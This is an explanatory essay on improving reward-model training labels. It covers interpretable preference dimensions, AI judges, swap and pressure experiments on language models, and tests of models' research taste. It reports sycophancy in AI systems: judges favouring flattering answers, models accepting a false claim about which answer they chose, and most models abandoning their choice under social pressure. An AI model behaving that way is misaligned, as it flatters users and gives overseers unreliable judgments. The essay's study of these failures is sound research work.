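A reward model's inferences would be easier to correct if people could read them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a way to state them in ordinary language. A language model suggests reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. After a person makes a choice, the program shows what it has inferred about three of the dimensions, for instance that the person "loves" emotional depth. The person can accept or correct these inferences.

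The program then looks for the list of weights θ that minimises

$$\text{penalty for wrongly predicted choices} + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \bar{\theta} \rVert^2$$

where $\bar{\theta}$ contains the weights that the person's corrections imply, and μ sets how much the corrections count compared with the choices. (A further term, left out here, discourages large weights.)

The researchers tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films to watch. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows how much the program's accuracy changed in predicting choices it hadn't learned from.

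| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| People also accept or remove each inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (could be chance) |
| People also correct each inference on a five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The first row compares the named dimensions with random ones, which are a weak standard. Compared with dimensions that a statistical method picked to capture as much variation as possible, the named ones predicted choices better for dilemmas and about equally well for films. So developers can have readable dimensions without losing accuracy. Corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices.

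In every version of the experiment, people preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections. They did so even in the film version in which removing inferences didn't improve predictions. This recalls Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people can be pleased with a description of their preferences even if it doesn't predict what they will choose.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 dimensions for answers from AI models, including conciseness, actionability and emotional resonance, but didn't test them with people. These dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15–17% in dilemmas, films and wines. Much of the remaining variation, such as the topic of the answer, may be irrelevant to what people like, but raters could still be reacting to many things that aren't on the list.

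For the business plan, the program might show a rater who chose A the statement "You love emotional resonance and are indifferent to depth." A rater who had overlooked the cost error might object to the second half, and the developer would learn that the rater cares about depth, which the label couldn't show. A rater who had chosen A for a reason outside the 15 dimensions would have nothing to correct.

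### Replacing the rater

Developers can also have a language model choose between answers using written principles. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, mostly explains why the models should behave in certain ways rather than listing rules. Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to rely less on human choices, since in their theory sycophancy comes from raters' preferences. But the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattering answers much more often than people did, so replacing raters can make sycophancy worse.

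Wu repeated the swap experiment with 15 language models in place of people. Each model chose between two answers and explained why. Wu then replied with something like "Great, so you preferred Response A", although the model had chosen B, and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with the swap in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases, more often when their original preference was weak.

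This looks much better than the human result, but the models could reread their own earlier explanation. Wu therefore reran the test with the models giving only a letter in the first step. Four of the 15 now accepted the wrong choice significantly more often, with the largest increase in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models noticed nearly every swap in both versions, and one did better without its explanation. Wu's abstract describes blindness to the swaps as rising from near zero to over 50%, which fits DeepSeek-R1 but not the typical model.

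The models did worst under social pressure. When Wu told them correctly what they had chosen but pushed them to change their minds, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. (This covers 13 of the 15 models, because Wu excluded two for a flaw in the procedure.) The result matters if a developer wants AI judges to discuss answers with each other, as *TASTE* did. A judge that had spotted the cost error might drop its objection as soon as another judge praised A. The result doesn't mean that 91% of AI labels are unreliable, because in ordinary labelling nobody argues with the judge after it has chosen. Most of the 15 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist pressure better.

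#### Can models learn expert taste?

A model can apply the principle "point out errors in the user's costs" without sharing an expert's feel for a good plan. Baig and colleagues tested whether models share experts' feel for research proposals. They selected 92 pairs in which the researchers' preference was confident and their scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

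With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points either way, so the test is weak evidence of which model is best. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 were part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two proposals for the same question give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A rater who judges business advice by whether it sounds responsive would be making a somewhat similar mistake.

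A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the researchers announced *TASTE*, objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the human experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used very little text to reason and couldn't search the web. If so, the test compares first impressions more than considered opinions, which makes it more relevant to ordinary rating work, where people decide quickly, than to how well a model could judge research with more reasoning and web search.

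The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposal is better. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured taste by results instead. Models and human experts each designed a series of experiments on eight problems in AI research, and the same coding assistant carried them out for every model. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' scores with less than half the computing power, although the margin of error runs from slightly more efficient than the experts to more than four times as efficient. So models can have very good judgment about what to try next when they can see how each experiment turns out. In *TASTE*, as with most advice to nervous users, nobody tells the model afterwards whether its choice was good.

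### Keeping a judgment that nobody can explain yet

Suppose a rater rejects a warm, well-organised answer because it "feels off". The rater is right, because the answer relies on a sales forecast that no new café could meet, but the rater has only half noticed this and can't name it. The remedies treat this judgment very differently.

| Remedy | What happens to "it feels off" |
|---|---|
| Requiring a reason for every choice | The rater invents a reason or the developer discards the label |
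| Scores for tone and correctness only | It disappears unless it lowers one of the two scores |
| Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant | The reward model learns to ignore the forecast |
| Discussion between raters | A partner may find the flaw, or talk the rater out of the objection |
| Swapping labels on warm answers that lost | The label now rewards the flawed answer |
| Personalising format | The judgment survives |
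| A penalty on agreement | The judgment survives, and may gain force if the detector notices that the answer endorses the forecast |
| An AI judge with written principles | It never enters the data unless a principle covers it or the judge spots the flaw |

Filtering labels by confidence has a similar drawback. Imagine 1,000 pairs, of which 100 contain a flaw that raters sense but can't name. They choose correctly in 65% of those pairs, without much confidence, and in 80% of the others. If the developer discards the unconfident labels, accuracy rises from 78.5% to 80%, but the reward model no longer gets any labels about the flaw. The discarded labels did contain information, since raters who were guessing would get 65 or more out of 100 right less than once in 500 attempts. *TASTE* needed the filter because its purpose was to test models against reliable answers, whereas a reward model can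 learn from many weak signals.

Developers can keep the vague judgment and still get much of the benefit of separate scores if they also ask for an overall score. Baig and colleagues had researchers score two narrower aspects of each proposal as well as the proposal overall, and took the labels from the overall score. An overall score also makes unexplained reactions easy to find. If an answer gets 5 for tone, 4 for correctness and only 2 overall, the rater has reacted to something the other scores don't cover. One such score may be due to a bad mood, but if several raters give it independently, an expert should look for the cause. OpenAI's testers had this kind of impression of GPT-4o. Once someone identifies the problem, such as flattery or an impossible sales forecast, developers can add it to the rubric and test for it directly.
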